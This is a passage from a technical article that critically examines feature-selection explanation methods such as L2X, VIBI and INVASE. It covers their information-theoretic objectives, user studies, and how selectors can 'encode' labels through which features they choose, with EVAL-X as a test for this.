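$$I(x;t)\ \le\ I\big(x;(x,z)\big)=I(x;z)+H(x\mid z)\ \le\ I(x;z)+H(x).$$

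For discrete inputs, such as words from a fixed vocabulary or pixels with 256 brightness levels, the expression in the middle equals $H(x)$, because any information the mask gives about the review reduces the remaining uncertainty by the same amount. The first step therefore shows that $I(x;t)$ is at most $H(x)$. This is true of any selector, since nothing can carry more information about a review than the review contains. The last step adds $I(x;z)$ to this bound, although the bound is valid without it. Driving the penalty to zero only brings the bound back down to $H(x)$, so a low penalty guarantees nothing more about $I(x;t)$.

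The missing part has a simple form. If the mask is recoverable from the masked review, as it is when no selected chunk consists entirely of zeros, then

$$I(x;t)=I(x;z)+H(t\mid z).$$

The first term is the information carried by the selector's choice of positions. The second is the information carried by the words at those positions, and the loss does not penalize this information.

The gap can be large. A mask that always keeps the first $k$ words is the same for every review, so $I(x;z)=0$, yet the approximator receives those $k$ words in full. In an invented set of five-word reviews, the first word is one of 64 equally likely words, and "the" is equally likely to be in any of the other four places. One selector always keeps the first word, and another always keeps "the".

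| Selector | $I(x;z)$ | $I(x;t)$ | Penalty with uniform $r(z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the first word | 0 bits | 6 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Keeps "the" | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2.32 bits |

The selector that keeps the first word conveys three times as much about the review, but it has the lower $I(x;z)$. If $r(z)$ matches each selector's own average choices, the penalty equals $I(x;z)$ and ranks the two in the wrong order. If $r(z)$ is uniform, the penalties are identical. This problem arises because VIBI's random code is only the mask, while the bottleneck is the mask multiplied by the input. In the original deep information bottleneck, the code is itself the bottleneck, so the divergence bounds the quantity that the objective penalizes.

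The penalty's effect depends on $r(z)$. The programmer willisk, who re-implemented VIBI for images, writes that its only difference from L2X is a term that effectively increases the entropy of the distribution over masks. That fits a uniform $r(z)$, which pushes the selector to spread its probability more evenly over the chunks. But the final explanation depends only on the ranking of the scores, so if the penalty flattens the scores without changing their order, the explanation stays the same. The penalty could still limit encoding, in which the choice of features itself conveys the prediction, because encoding requires masks that vary with the input.

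### Does the penalty discourage repeated words?

The "great, great" example fails for a related reason. The penalty depends only on the probabilities that the selector assigns to positions, not on what the words mean or whether they are alike. If the fourth word of a review is "great", and the ninth is "great" in one copy and "thought-provoking" in another, the penalty is the same for both copies as long as the selector assigns them the same probabilities.

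An exact penalty on $I(x;t)$ would not help either, and might make repetition more likely. Mutual information is an average over all reviews and doesn't measure how much an explanation overlaps with one document. For example, a selector might always keep the same two positions. If the words there are always identical, and equally likely to be any of 16 words, the pair conveys 4 bits about the review. If the two words are drawn independently from the same 16, the pair conveys 8 bits. An exact information bottleneck would therefore penalize the repetitive pair less.

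The $I(t;y)$ term, which L2X already has, is what discourages repetition, because a second "great" usually adds less information about the label than a new and relevant word.

The available measurements don't show a clear effect of the penalty. Bang and colleagues tuned their settings for the best fidelity, and they report no count of repeated or synonymous words. In the supplement, they vary $\beta$ from 0.001 to 100. With two possible labels, a selection can convey at most 1 bit about the label, so at $\beta=100$ a divergence of 0.01 bits would cancel the largest possible gain. Yet rationale fidelity for five words was 65.4% at $\beta=100$ and 65.7% at $\beta=0.1$. For images, they observe that when they raise $k$, VIBI tends to add patches that are the same as or close to those it had already picked, as well as patches that capture something new.

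Vo and colleagues measured repetition, although they regard it as a virtue. Their score groups the ten selected words into clusters of duplicates and synonyms, and they count fewer clusters as better brevity. By VIBI's criterion, more clusters would be better because they mean less redundancy. VIBI averaged more clusters than L2X on all three kinds of text: 3.86 versus 2.51 on film reviews, 4.56 versus 4.36 on hate-speech posts, and 4.07 versus 3.94 on news articles.

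These differences are in the direction that Bang and colleagues would want, but the penalty may not be the cause. A scattered selection also produces more clusters, and about 31% of VIBI's selections from the film reviews were punctuation or stopwords (common words such as "the"), compared with 13% for L2X. When Vo and colleagues varied the strength of VIBI's penalty from 0.1 to 2.0 on the film reviews, at three temperatures, the average number of clusters stayed between 3.81 and 3.90. The hate-speech and news results varied more, with no steady trend. The tests did not include VIBI at $\beta=0$, which would have separated the effect of the penalty from that of other differences between the two implementations.

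One example in the VIBI paper closely resembles the "great, great" case. A review of an action film mentions "great trash", "great moustaches" and "a great party tape". VIBI's ten words include "great" twice and L2X's include it three times, so VIBI's selection is slightly less repetitive. But VIBI's other words include "mcnamara", "dragon" and "into", which do little to explain why the black box labelled the review positive.

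### How well did people understand the selections?

The strongest evidence for VIBI in the original paper comes from two tests with people. In the first, Bang and colleagues gave workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk five words from a film review and asked whether its main sentiment was positive, negative or neutral. All the workers held the site's "Masters" qualification for high performance. The test used only reviews that the black box had labelled correctly, 200 for VIBI and 100 for each other method, and five workers judged each review.

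Workers gave the black box's label in 44.7% of cases with VIBI and 35.6% with L2X. The paper concludes that VIBI better captures the words that contributed most to the black box's decision. The supplement breaks the answers down further, and adding up its figures gives a different picture. (Saliency here is a version of the gradient-based method that averages out noise.)

| Method | Right | Wrong | Neutral | Right, leaving out neutral answers |
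|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIBI | 44.7% | 33.1% | 22.3% | 57.5% |
| L2X | 35.6% | 18.8% | 45.6% | 65.4% |
| Saliency | 34.2% | 23.6% | 42.2% | 59.2% |
| LIME | 33.8% | 17.4% | 48.8% | 66.0% |

People named a sentiment much more often when shown VIBI's words than when shown L2X's. The share of right answers was 9.1 percentage points higher, and the share of wrong answers was 14.3 points higher. When people shown VIBI's words did name a sentiment, they were right 57.5% of the time, the lowest rate of the four methods. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

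Leaving out neutral answers ignores the fact that an explanation isn't very useful if it leaves half its readers undecided. Bang and colleagues note that LIME often selects words such as "that" and "is", which explains why its readers seldom gave a wrong answer. A compromise is to count each neutral answer as half right, as if the worker had guessed. L2X then scores about 58% and VIBI about 56%, so VIBI's lead depends on counting neutral answers as wrong.

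The paper gives no margin of error for this test. If all the answers were independent, the 9.1-point lead over L2X would be about 3.4 standard errors. If the five workers who read the same words always agreed, the effective sample sizes would be only 200 and 100 reviews, and the lead would be about 1.5 standard errors. The actual figure is between these two.

The second test used handwritten digits. Sixteen graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning, looked at images with four highlighted patches of 4 × 4 pixels. They scored each explanation from 0, for randomly highlighted pixels, to 5, for pixels that concisely capture the key characteristics of the digit. They scored 100 images for each method, with an average of 4.26 students per image. VIBI averaged 3.526, Saliency 3.448, L2X 1.936 and LIME 1.369.

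VIBI has a large advantage over L2X here and leads on all ten digits. The gap is widest for the digit 1 (3.913 against 1.263) and narrowest for 0 (3.000 against 2.333). VIBI and Saliency are nearly tied, with VIBI ahead on six digits and behind on four.

The digit test is also the only one with redundancy in its scale, and it gives some support to the claim that VIBI's selections are more concise. But it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. If the black box recognized a digit by a patch of empty background where another digit would have a stroke, a method that correctly highlighted that patch could have received a low score.

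### Can explanations show when to trust a prediction?

Bang and colleagues also tried VIBI on a medical problem. T cells, a type of immune cell, carry receptors that bind to particular *epitopes*, which here are short protein fragments that cancer cells display. Predicting which receptor binds to which epitope would help researchers select or engineer T cells that destroy tumours. Few binding pairs are known compared with the roughly $10^{10}$ different receptors in a single person.

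The black box was a convolutional network that takes a receptor and an epitope, each written as a sequence of amino acids, and predicts whether they bind. Bang and colleagues trained it on data from VDJdb, a public database. Their dataset had 5,784 pairs, half binding and half not, with 4,363 different receptors but only 21 epitopes. The network's recall, the share of binding pairs it recognized, was 0.79 on this database but 0.40 on 9,328 pairs from a second database, IEDB.

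To find out which new predictions to trust, they used VIBI with single amino acids as chunks and a separate selector for each of the two sequences. They then looked for *matched explanations*. An IEDB receptor has a match if VIBI highlights the same amino acids in the same positions as in a VDJdb receptor that binds to the same epitope. In their example, VIBI highlights S and Y in both receptors, ASSARATDTQY and ASSGRSQETQY.

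The network gave significantly higher binding scores to IEDB pairs with a match than to pairs without one. The difference held for five of the six epitopes that appear in both databases. For the sixth, the p-value was 0.41. Bang and colleagues conclude that when a receptor has a match, "we safely follow the positive decision" of the black box.

The data can't support that rule. The IEDB set contains only pairs that bind, so every positive prediction on it is correct, with or without a match. The experiment shows that the network misses fewer true pairs when there is a match. To decide whether to act on a positive prediction, a doctor needs to know how often such predictions are wrong, and measuring that requires pairs that don't bind. The method also needs known binding receptors for the same epitope, and only six of the 98 epitopes in the IEDB set also appear in the VDJdb set.

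Similarity between the sequences could also explain the result. The two receptors in the example share the same amino acid at seven of their eleven positions. A network often does better on inputs that resemble its training data, and similar receptors are also more likely to get the same highlighted positions. Comparing the sequences directly, without any explanation method, might identify the reliable predictions just as well. Bang and colleagues do not report this comparison, and they did not try L2X on this task, so we cannot tell from the study whether the penalty contributed anything.

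## Why do the selected features depend on the approximator's accuracy?

L2X and VIBI are designed to select features that carry a lot of information about the black box's label. Both measure that information indirectly, by how well the approximator predicts the label from the selected features. A set of features can score badly because it carries little information or because the approximator can't use the information it carries, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

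### Splitting the objective into information and error

Take one fixed set of features $S$. Let $P$ be the true distribution of the label given those features, and $Q$ the approximator's estimate of it. The objective that Chen and colleagues maximize, the average of $\log Q$, falls short of the average of $\log P$ by the average KL divergence between the two distributions. Since the average of $\log P$ equals $I(X_S;Y)-H(Y)$, the objective is

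$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(Y\mid X_S)\big]=I(X_S;Y)-H(Y)-\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)\big].$$

The entropy $H(Y)$ is the same for every selection, so training ranks selections by their information about $Y$ minus the approximator's error on them. VIBI also subtracts its penalty, but the first term of its objective splits into the same entropy, information and error terms.

With a perfect approximator, the error would be zero for every set, and the most informative set would rank first. It would also rank first if the approximator were equally bad on every set. The ranking goes wrong when the approximator is much more accurate on some sets than on others.

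The same thing happens with a single review. The best words to select are those that bring the approximator's output closest to the black box's output on the full review. Suppose again that the black box gives "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" a 0.9 probability of being positive. Its average output is 0.88 over reviews with "acting, superb" in the same positions and 0.8 over reviews with "but, superb". If the approximator outputs these averages, the loss is 0.472 bits for "acting, superb" and 0.522 bits for "but, superb", so "acting, superb" is the better selection under Theorem 1. But if the approximator outputs 0.7 for "acting, superb" and the correct 0.8 for "but, superb", the loss for "acting, superb" rises to 0.637 bits, and training favours "but, superb" instead.

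### How a weak approximator picks the wrong features

An extreme case shows how large the effect can be. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent fair coins with values 0 and 1, and let the black box output $Y=X_1\text{ XOR }X_2$, which is 1 when the coins differ and 0 otherwise. A third feature, $X_3$, agrees with $Y$ 70% of the time, but the black box ignores it. The selector must choose one pair of features for all inputs.

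The pair $\{X_1,X_2\}$ determines the label $Y$, so it carries 1 bit of information about $Y$. Pairing $X_3$ with one of the coins adds nothing to $X_3$ alone, because a single coin is independent of both $Y$ and $X_3$. Such a pair carries $1-H(0.7)\approx0.12$ bits, where $H(0.7)$ is the entropy of a 70/30 split.

Now suppose the approximator is a logistic regression, which adds up the features with fixed weights and converts the total into a probability. It cannot represent XOR, because changing $X_1$ from 0 to 1 should raise the probability of label 1 when $X_2=0$ and lower it when $X_2=1$, but a fixed weight always moves the probability in the same direction. The four combinations of coins are equally likely, so these effects cancel, and the model does best by outputting 0.5 every time, which gives an error of one bit on this pair. With $X_3$, it can output exactly the right probabilities,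 0.7 and 0.3.

| Pair | Information about $Y$ | Approximator's error | Objective | Black box repeats its label on the masked input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{X_1,X_2\}$ | 1 bit | 1 bit | −1 | 100% |
| $\{X_1,X_3\}$ | 0.12 bits | 0 | −0.88 | 50% |
| $\{X_2,X_3\}$ | 0.12 bits | 0 | −0.88 | 50% |

Training therefore favours a pair that includes $X_3$, so the explanation includes a feature that the black box ignores and omits one of the two that it uses. Checking the approximator on the selected pair would not reveal the mistake, because its probabilities are exactly right for that pair and wrong for the rejected one. A fidelity score on the selected features would also miss the mistake, since it doesn't measure how well the approximator would have done with other features.

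Running the black box on the masked input would reveal the problem in this case. With $X_2$ set to zero, the black box outputs $X_1$, which matches its original label only half the time. L2X and VIBI don't run this check during training. Post-hoc accuracy is measured this way, but only after the selector is trained.

A network with a hidden layer can represent XOR, and even a poor fit would reverse the ranking. If the approximator gave the correct label a probability of 0.55 in all four cases, the objective for $\{X_1,X_2\}$ would be about −0.86, better than −0.88. But joint training can prevent the approximator from fitting XOR even this well. $X_3$ helps from the start, while $X_1$ and $X_2$ help only after the approximator has learned to combine them. Suppose the selector's single-draw probabilities drift early to 0.49 for $X_1$, 0.49 for $X_3$ and 0.02 for $X_2$. Two draws then give the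 mask $\{X_1,X_2\}$ only about 2% of the time, so the approximator is rarely trained on that pair.

L2X's success on Chen and colleagues' own XOR data does not rule this out, because the other eight features there were pure noise and none could serve as an easy substitute like $X_3$. Film reviews contain many such substitutes, because a reviewer who writes "not bad at all" usually adds some plainly positive words too.

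### When does the objective measure information about the black box?

According to Covert and colleagues, a method like L2X can be said to measure information only if its prediction after removing the unselected features equals the black box's average output over all inputs that share the selected values, with each input weighted by how often it occurs. The loss for one input is then, apart from a constant, the KL divergence between the black box's full output and that average. The black box itself does not have to be accurate.

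Covert and colleagues also prove that an approximator can meet this condition if it minimizes a suitable loss, such as cross-entropy, on subsets drawn independently of the inputs. L2X uses cross-entropy, but its selector reads the input before choosing the subset, so they conclude that L2X's approximator may not match the true average.

For example, suppose 100 reviews contain "superb" and the black box labels 80 of them positive. The selector picks the word in 72 of the positive reviews and 8 of the negative ones. The approximator then receives "superb" from 80 reviews, 90% of them positive, and learns to output 0.9, even though only 80% of all reviews containing the word are positive. The decomposition of the objective still holds, but $P$ is now the distribution of labels among inputs that produce the same masked input. That distribution depends partly on the selector's own choices, which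 makes encoding possible.

Even if L2X met the condition, a feature could score well without the black box using it, as Covert and colleagues also warn. This is hard to avoid because training queries the black box only on complete inputs, so two black boxes that give the same outputs on the training data provide the same training signal. Suppose the XOR data had a fourth feature that always equalled $Y$. One black box could compute XOR from the coins and another could copy the fourth feature. Neither L2X nor VIBI could distinguish them, however accurate the approximator. Covert and colleagues suggest that interventional methods, which change a feature without adjusting the features that usually vary with it, may be better for users who want to know how a model calculates its predictions.

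### How much accuracy comes from the selected chunks?

Bang and colleagues compare approximator fidelity, which they measure with softened masks, to rationale fidelity, which they measure with strict masks. The table shows their main results as percentages, with VIBI's penalty weight set to 0.1.

| Selected chunks | L2X, softened mask | L2X, strict mask | VIBI, softened mask | VIBI, strict mask |
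|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: 1 sentence | 87.6 | 72.7 | 87.7 | 73.1 |
| Film reviews: 5 words | 73.8 | 63.8 | 74.4 | 65.7 |
| Film reviews: 1 chunk of 5 words | 75.9 | 60.1 | 76.4 | 63.2 |
| Film reviews: 3 chunks of 5 words | 83.3 | 69.4 | 83.5 | 66.0 |
| Digits: 16 patches of 2×2 pixels | 93.4 | 73.5 | 94.8 | 77.1 |
| Digits: 24 patches of 2×2 pixels | 95.1 | 77.6 | 95.3 | 85.6 |
| Digits: 40 patches of 2×2 pixels | 96.7 | 81.1 | 96.2 | 91.5 |
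| Digits: 4 patches of 4×4 pixels | 95.3 | 65.0 | 94.8 | 77.5 |
| Digits: 6 patches of 4×4 pixels | 95.7 | 51.1 | 95.6 | 70.1 |
| Digits: 10 patches of 4×4 pixels | 96.5 | 83.5 | 96.7 | 93.3 |

Every score is lower under the strict mask, which gives the approximator only the selected patches. With six 4×4 patches, L2X's approximator matches the black box on 95.7% of images under softened masks but on only 51.1% under the strict mask. VIBI's match rate drops from 95.6% to 70.1%. Someone who saw only the softened-mask scores would conclude that six patches are nearly enough to reproduce the black box's answers.

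For five words from a film review, the strict-mask scores are 63.8% and 65.7%, and the F1-scores in the supplement are 48.6% for L2X and 51.2% for VIBI. An F1-score combines the share of a label's cases that a model identifies with the share of its predictions of that label that are correct. If the labels were evenly split, random guessing would score about 50% on both measures. Approximators this weak give little reason to trust that the five words are the most informative ones.

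A simple approximator can be more accurate than a deep one. With five words selected, LIME's linear models matched the black box in 75.6% of cases, more than L2X or VIBI did even with softened masks. LIME also did better than both when the chunks were single pixels. However, LIME has an easier task because it fits a new model to each input.

### How unselected chunks leak through the mask

The drop under the strict mask suggests that the approximator was using chunks outside the selection. The softened mask shrinks the values in these chunks but does not erase them. If the background of a digit image is 0 and the strokes are positive, the strokes stay positive under any positive mask weight, so a network with large enough internal weights can still recover the whole digit. The approximator can then predict well whichever patches the selector picks, so training does little to make the selector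 pick the right ones.

The size of the leak depends on the temperature $\tau$. In a single draw, a chunk whose noisy score is 2.2 below the highest gets $e^{-2.2/\tau}$ times the top chunk's weight. This ratio is about $3 \times 10^{-10}$ at $\tau=0.1$, which is too small for most networks to use, but it rises to 4% at $\tau=0.7$ and 11% at $\tau=1$. Bang and colleagues tried five temperatures from 0.1 to 1 and kept the settings with the best fidelity on their validation data, but they don't specify which fidelity score they used. If it was approximator fidelity, the tuning would have favoured settings that leak.

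Leakage is probably not the only reason for the gap. Each approximator-fidelity prediction uses twelve random masks, which can contain different patches. With six draws per mask, that makes 72 draws from only 49 patches. If the selector gave all patches equal probability, these draws would cover about 77% of the image on average, even with no leakage. The approximator also trains only on softened masks, so it may do worse on strict ones. Testing it on twelve random strict masks would help separate these causes, but Bang and colleagues do not report that test.

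### Does VIBI's penalty make the approximator rely on the selection?

VIBI scores higher than L2X under the strict mask in nine of the ten settings in the table. Bang and colleagues take this as evidence that the penalty helps information flow through the explanation alone. The exception is the setting with three 5-word chunks, where L2X scores 69.4% and VIBI 66.0%. None of the six penalty weights they tried closes this gap, since VIBI stays between 66.0% and 66.2% at all of them.

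The supplement has five more settings for the digits, and L2X leads in three of them at the same penalty weight of 0.1. With twenty 4×4 patches, L2X scores 95.4% and VIBI scores 93.4%. L2X is also slightly ahead with 64 and with 96 single pixels.

If the penalty caused VIBI's advantage, fidelity should change in a fairly regular way as the penalty grows. With six 4×4 patches it does not:

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | 0 (L2X) | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
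|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale fidelity | 51.1% | 85.8% | 70.6% | 70.1% | 70.8% | 69.0% | 73.0% |

A tiny penalty raises the score by almost 35 points, and a penalty ten times larger removes nearly half of that gain. L2X's results are just as irregular. Its score drops from 65.0% with four patches to 51.1% with six, then rises to 83.5% with ten, although selecting more patches should make prediction easier. Differences between training runs could plausibly explain these swings, and could also explain much of VIBI's lead with six patches.

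Bang and colleagues trained each method three times and reported the best result. If scores are roughly normally distributed across runs, the best of three is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Reporting the best run therefore favours less stable methods, and a user who trains the networks once should expect a lower score. The paper's 95% confidence intervals, about ±0.8 points for the film reviews, match those calculated from the number of test cases alone, so they don't appear to include the variation between runs.

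### Training on the true labels

A more accurate approximator would fix the XOR example, but accuracy alone does not ensure that the selected features explain the black box. In *Explanation-based Counterfactual Retraining (XCR)*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested training without the black box. They kept VIBI's selector and approximator but trained the approximator to predict the true labels instead of the black box's outputs.

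They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The black box was a wide residual network, a type of deep image classifier, and the chunks were patches of 2×2 pixels. They then ran the black box on the selected patches alone and measured the *average drop*, which is the fall in its probability for the class, as a fraction of its probability on the full image. Images on which the probability rises count as zero, and a lower average drop is better. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results.

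| Patches kept | $\beta$ | Accuracy, trained on black box | Accuracy, trained on labels | Average drop, trained on black box | Average drop, trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (6.25%) | 0.1 | 64.9% | 55.0% | 71.7% | 35.9% |
| 32 (12.5%) | 0.1 | 73.7% | 76.5% | 19.2% | 11.9% |
| 32 (12.5%) | 0.01 | 33.4% | 79.1% | 6.5% | 53.9% |
| 32 (12.5%) | 0.001 | 75.8% | 75.1% | 67.0% | 14.3% |
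| 64 (25%) | 0.1 | 78.6% | 82.8% | 9.0% | 1.5% |

Training on the labels gave a smaller average drop than VIBI in six of the nine CIFAR-10 settings. Results on CIFAR-100 were also mixed. With 32 patches, label training had the smaller drop at $\beta=0.01$ (19.3% versus 45.5% for VIBI) but the larger drop at $\beta=0.001$ (64.2% versus 51.0%). Liu and colleagues see no significant difference between the two approaches overall and conclude that imitating the black box is unnecessary.

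The CIFAR-10 results also suggest that the approximator's accuracy may be a poor measure of how well the selection explains the black box. Of the three VIBI settings with 32 patches, the one with the least accurate approximator (33.4%) had the smallest average drop (6.5%), and the one with the most accurate (75.8%) had the largest (67.0%). However, three results are too few to establish a pattern, and the black box may behave oddly on images that are mostly blank.

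A selector trained on true labels picks the parts of an image that some network can use to predict the right answer. Those parts explain a particular black box only to the extent that it uses them too. It is hard to test whether it does on CIFAR-10, because a standard network of the type used as the black box classifies about 96% of test images correctly, according to figures Liu and colleagues cite, so its outputs and the true labels are nearly the same training target. The two differ more on CIFAR-100, where such a network classifies about 80% correctly.

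The difference matters most when the black box is wrong. Bang and colleagues show a negative film review that their black box labelled positive, and attribute the error to positive words such as "enjoyable" and "exciting". A selector trained on the true labels would learn to pick words that indicate a negative review. Those words might summarize the reviewer's opinion well, but they would not explain why the black box got it wrong.

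Liu and colleagues raise a similar concern about L2X and VIBI, writing that the explanations may depend little on the black box's internal structure and heavily on the structure and parameters of the explaining model. They therefore retrain the black box with the masked images added to its training data. The retrained black box made the same prediction from the masked image as from the full image for 97.2% to 98.5% of CIFAR-10 images and about 88% of CIFAR-100 images. However, it is a different model, so this agreement does not show that the selected patches explained the original model's predictions.

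## Can the choice of features give away the answer?

An approximator receives the values of the selected features, but it can also use which features were selected to predict the black box's label. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, describe a selector that picks a period whenever the prediction is positive and a comma whenever it is negative. The approximator can then predict every label correctly, even though the punctuation played no part in the black box's decision. This is called *encoding* because the selector's choice of features conveys the prediction, whatever their values.

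### A counterexample to Theorem 1

Theorem 1 in the L2X paper gives a formula for the best subset of features on each input. A case with two features shows that a selector that follows this formula can have lower mutual information $I(X_S;Y)$ than another selector, which contradicts a plain reading of the theorem.

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The black box's label $Y$ is "differ" if their values differ and "agree" if they match. The selector picks one feature ($k=1$). Either feature's value alone leaves the label at 50/50, so it carries zero bits of information about the label. The formula gives both features a score of 1 bit on every input, so all selectors tie, and none should convey any information about the label.

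The following selector conveys all of it:

| $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Label | Selected feature | Masked input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | differ | $X_1$ | (+1, 0) |
| −1 | +1 | differ | $X_1$ | (−1, 0) |
| +1 | +1 | agree | $X_2$ | (0, +1) |
| −1 | −1 | agree | $X_2$ | (0, −1) |

The selected value is +1 half the time under either label, so it is useless for prediction, but its position reveals the label. The approximator can learn that a number in the first place means "differ" and a number in the second means "agree", which reduces its loss from 1 bit to zero. The mutual information between the masked input and the label is 1 bit, the maximum.

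One step of the proof is wrong. Chen and colleagues correctly show that no selector beats the formula on the average of $\log\mathbb{P}_m(Y\mid X_S)$, where $\mathbb{P}_m(Y\mid x_S)$ averages over *all* inputs that share the selected values. They then add the entropy of the label and treat the result as the mutual information, which is valid only if the selector's choice adds nothing to what the values already reveal about the label. In the example, half of all inputs with $X_1=+1$ have the label "differ", but all the inputs with $X_1=+1$ for which the selector picks $X_1$ have that label.

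Hiding the positions would weaken the code but not remove it. Suppose the approximator receives only the selected feature's value, and the selector picks a +1 whenever the input contains one. The selector then picks a −1 only when both features are −1, so the label is always "agree". It picks a +1 for the other three inputs, two of which are labelled "differ". The selection still conveys 0.31 bits about the label, although the theorem allows none.

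### When does a selection encode?

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn the idea into a definition. They treat an explanation as a pair, consisting of the selected positions $v$ and the values $a$ at those positions. The explanation encodes if, with more than zero probability, it produces pairs for which the label still depends on whether the selector picked $v$ once the values are known. For such pairs,

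$$P(Y\mid X_v=a,\ \text{the selector picks } v)\ \neq\ P(Y\mid X_v=a).$$

When the selector picks $X_1=+1$ in the two-feature example, the left side is 1 for "differ" and the right side is 0.5. A selector that always picks $X_1$ gives a poor explanation, but it does not encode, because a choice that never varies can't carry information.

A selection can vary between inputs without encoding. It encodes when it depends on features outside the selection that provide more information about the label than the selected values do. Puli and colleagues describe non-encoding explanations as "what you see is what you get", but users of an encoding explanation may conclude that the unselected features are irrelevant when those features determined both the label and the selection.

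Codes can look less odd than the commas and periods. Puli and colleagues give the example of the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." A selector could recognise from "not great" that the review is negative, and then pick "terrible" because that word signals a negative review more reliably. Most readers would find "terrible" a convincing explanation, even though it describes the day and not the film.

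### Why joint training rewards encoding

Lemma 1 of Jethani and colleagues shows that a selector can encode the label by picking at most one feature per input. The best selector does this when the input determines the label without noise, there are at least as many features as classes, and the training objective includes a penalty that grows with the number of selected features. INVASE, which Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar published in 2019, trains a selector and an approximator jointly with such a penalty instead of a fixed $k$.

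In the proof, the selector classifies the input itself and assigns one feature to each class. The approximator learns which class each feature stands for. Images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels and only ten classes, so each class can have its own pixel. Selecting more pixels increases the penalty without improving the predictions.

L2X has no such penalty, but its fixed $k$ does not prevent encoding. If the values of $k$ features are not enough to determine the label, a selector that encodes has a lower loss than any that doesn't. If they are enough, the two kinds of selector can have the same loss, and the objective does not favor the one that doesn't encode.

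Another lemma by Jethani and colleagues extends the argument to uncertain labels by letting each possible selection stand for a list of class probabilities. The number of possible selections grows quickly with $k$. In Chen and colleagues' digit experiment, the selector chose four of 49 patches, which allows 211,876 different selections. With two classes, that is enough to encode the probability of an "8" to five decimal places. A selector can encode predictions this way only if it can classify the inputs well, but a deep network that reads the full input usually can.

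Lemma 2 concerns control-flow features, which determine which other features matter. In a medical example from Jethani and colleagues, the control-flow feature is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If a patient with chest pain has abnormal troponin, a heart scan is informative about the risk of death; if troponin is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector could use troponin to pick the appropriate image but leave troponin out of the selection. The approximator can infer from the presence of the heart scan that troponin was abnormal, so it predicts as well as it would with the troponin value. A doctor who reads the explanation would not learn that troponin influenced the prediction.

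The proof represents the label's dependence on the features as a decision tree, in which each branch ends in a different set of features. It compares a selector that picks every feature along the branch, including the control-flow features that determine which branch is taken, with one that picks only the features at its end. The end features are enough to identify the branch, so both selectors allow equally good predictions. The second has the smaller penalty because it omits the control-flow features. The comparison covers only these two selectors, so it does not rule out an even sparser code that happens to use troponin as a code word.

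### How does EVAL-X test for encoding?

To detect encoding, an evaluator has to judge the selected values without having learned the selector's code. EVAL-X is a separate network that Jethani and colleagues train on randomly masked inputs. For each training input $x$ with label $y$, they keep or mask every feature by a fair coin flip, independently of the input, and adjust the network's weights $\eta$ to solve

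$$\max_{\eta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log q_{\eta}(y\mid m(x,r))\big],\qquad r_i\sim\text{Bernoulli}(0.5),$$

where $m(x,r)$ is the input under the random mask $r$. The masks carry no information about the label, so the network can learn only from the values. The coin flips make every subset of features equally common, and for each subset the objective is highest when the network outputs the true label probabilities given those values. A perfectly trained EVAL-X is therefore correct for every possible selection.

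To score a method, Jethani and colleagues give EVAL-X the features the method selected and measure how often it predicts the label correctly. In EVAL-X's training data for the two-feature example, "differ" and "agree" occur equally often with $X_1=+1$, so EVAL-X outputs 0.5. Its accuracy is 50%, compared with 100% for the approximator that learned the code.

An older test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), trains a new model on masked inputs. Hooker and colleagues proposed it in 2019 because a model trained on full inputs may behave oddly on masked ones. Retraining solves that problem, but if the new model trains on the selector's own masks, it learns the code just as the approximator did and scores 100% in the two-feature example. Rationale fidelity, the agreement between approximator and black box under a strict mask, has the same weakness, because zeroing the unselected features removes their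 values but leaves the positions of the selected ones visible.

A reverse version of ROAR deletes the selected features and tests how well a new model predicts from the rest. Puli and colleagues show that this version fails to detect control-flow encoding. Suppose the label usually copies feature $a$ when $c=1$ and feature $b$ when $c=0$, and the selector picks $a$ or $b$ accordingly. When $c=1$, deleting $a$ leaves $b$ and $c$, which don't help predict the label without $a$. This version of ROAR therefore gives the selection a perfect score, even though it omits $c$.

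### Results for L2X and INVASE

Jethani and colleagues ran L2X and INVASE on the ten MNIST digits and on chest X-rays that were either normal or showed an enlarged heart. They also built BASE-X, a jointly trained comparison method.

| Data | Method | Approximator's accuracy | EVAL-X accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | L2X, 1 pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| Digits | INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| Digits | BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
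| Chest X-rays | L2X, $k=10$ | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Chest X-rays | INVASE | at least 73.0% | 52.3% |
| Chest X-rays | BASE-X | 74.3% | 51.7% |

A model that saw the full inputs reached 97.8% on the digits and 78.0% on the X-rays, so L2X lost little accuracy by selecting so few features. EVAL-X did little better than guessing from the same features. It scored 11.4% on the digits, about what a model would score by answering "1" for every test image. It scored 54.0% on the X-rays, where the classes are almost equally common. With 300 test images, that is about 1.4 standard errors above guessing.

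The one-pixel result is hard to explain without encoding. According to Puli and colleagues, the selected pixel is a black one from the background, which looks the same in a 3 as in an 8, so its value doesn't identify the digit. How the approximator gets the pixel's position depends on how the images represent black, because L2X multiplies the image by the mask. If black is zero, a selected black pixel is indistinguishable from an unselected one, and the approximator would have to rely on pixels that leak through a softened mask. If black has some other value, the position is visible.

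Two radiologists also compared the methods on 50 of the X-rays, which tested the plausibility of the selections rather than their faithfulness. For each X-ray, they saw the selections in random order, judged which ones provided enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart, and ranked them. L2X came last with an average rank of 3.57 out of 4, behind INVASE (2.85), BASE-X (2.29), and REAL-X, the alternative that Jethani and colleagues propose (1.08). Doctors diagnose the condition from the width and outline of the heart, and L2X often left out the regions that show them.

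### How often does L2X pick the control-flow feature?

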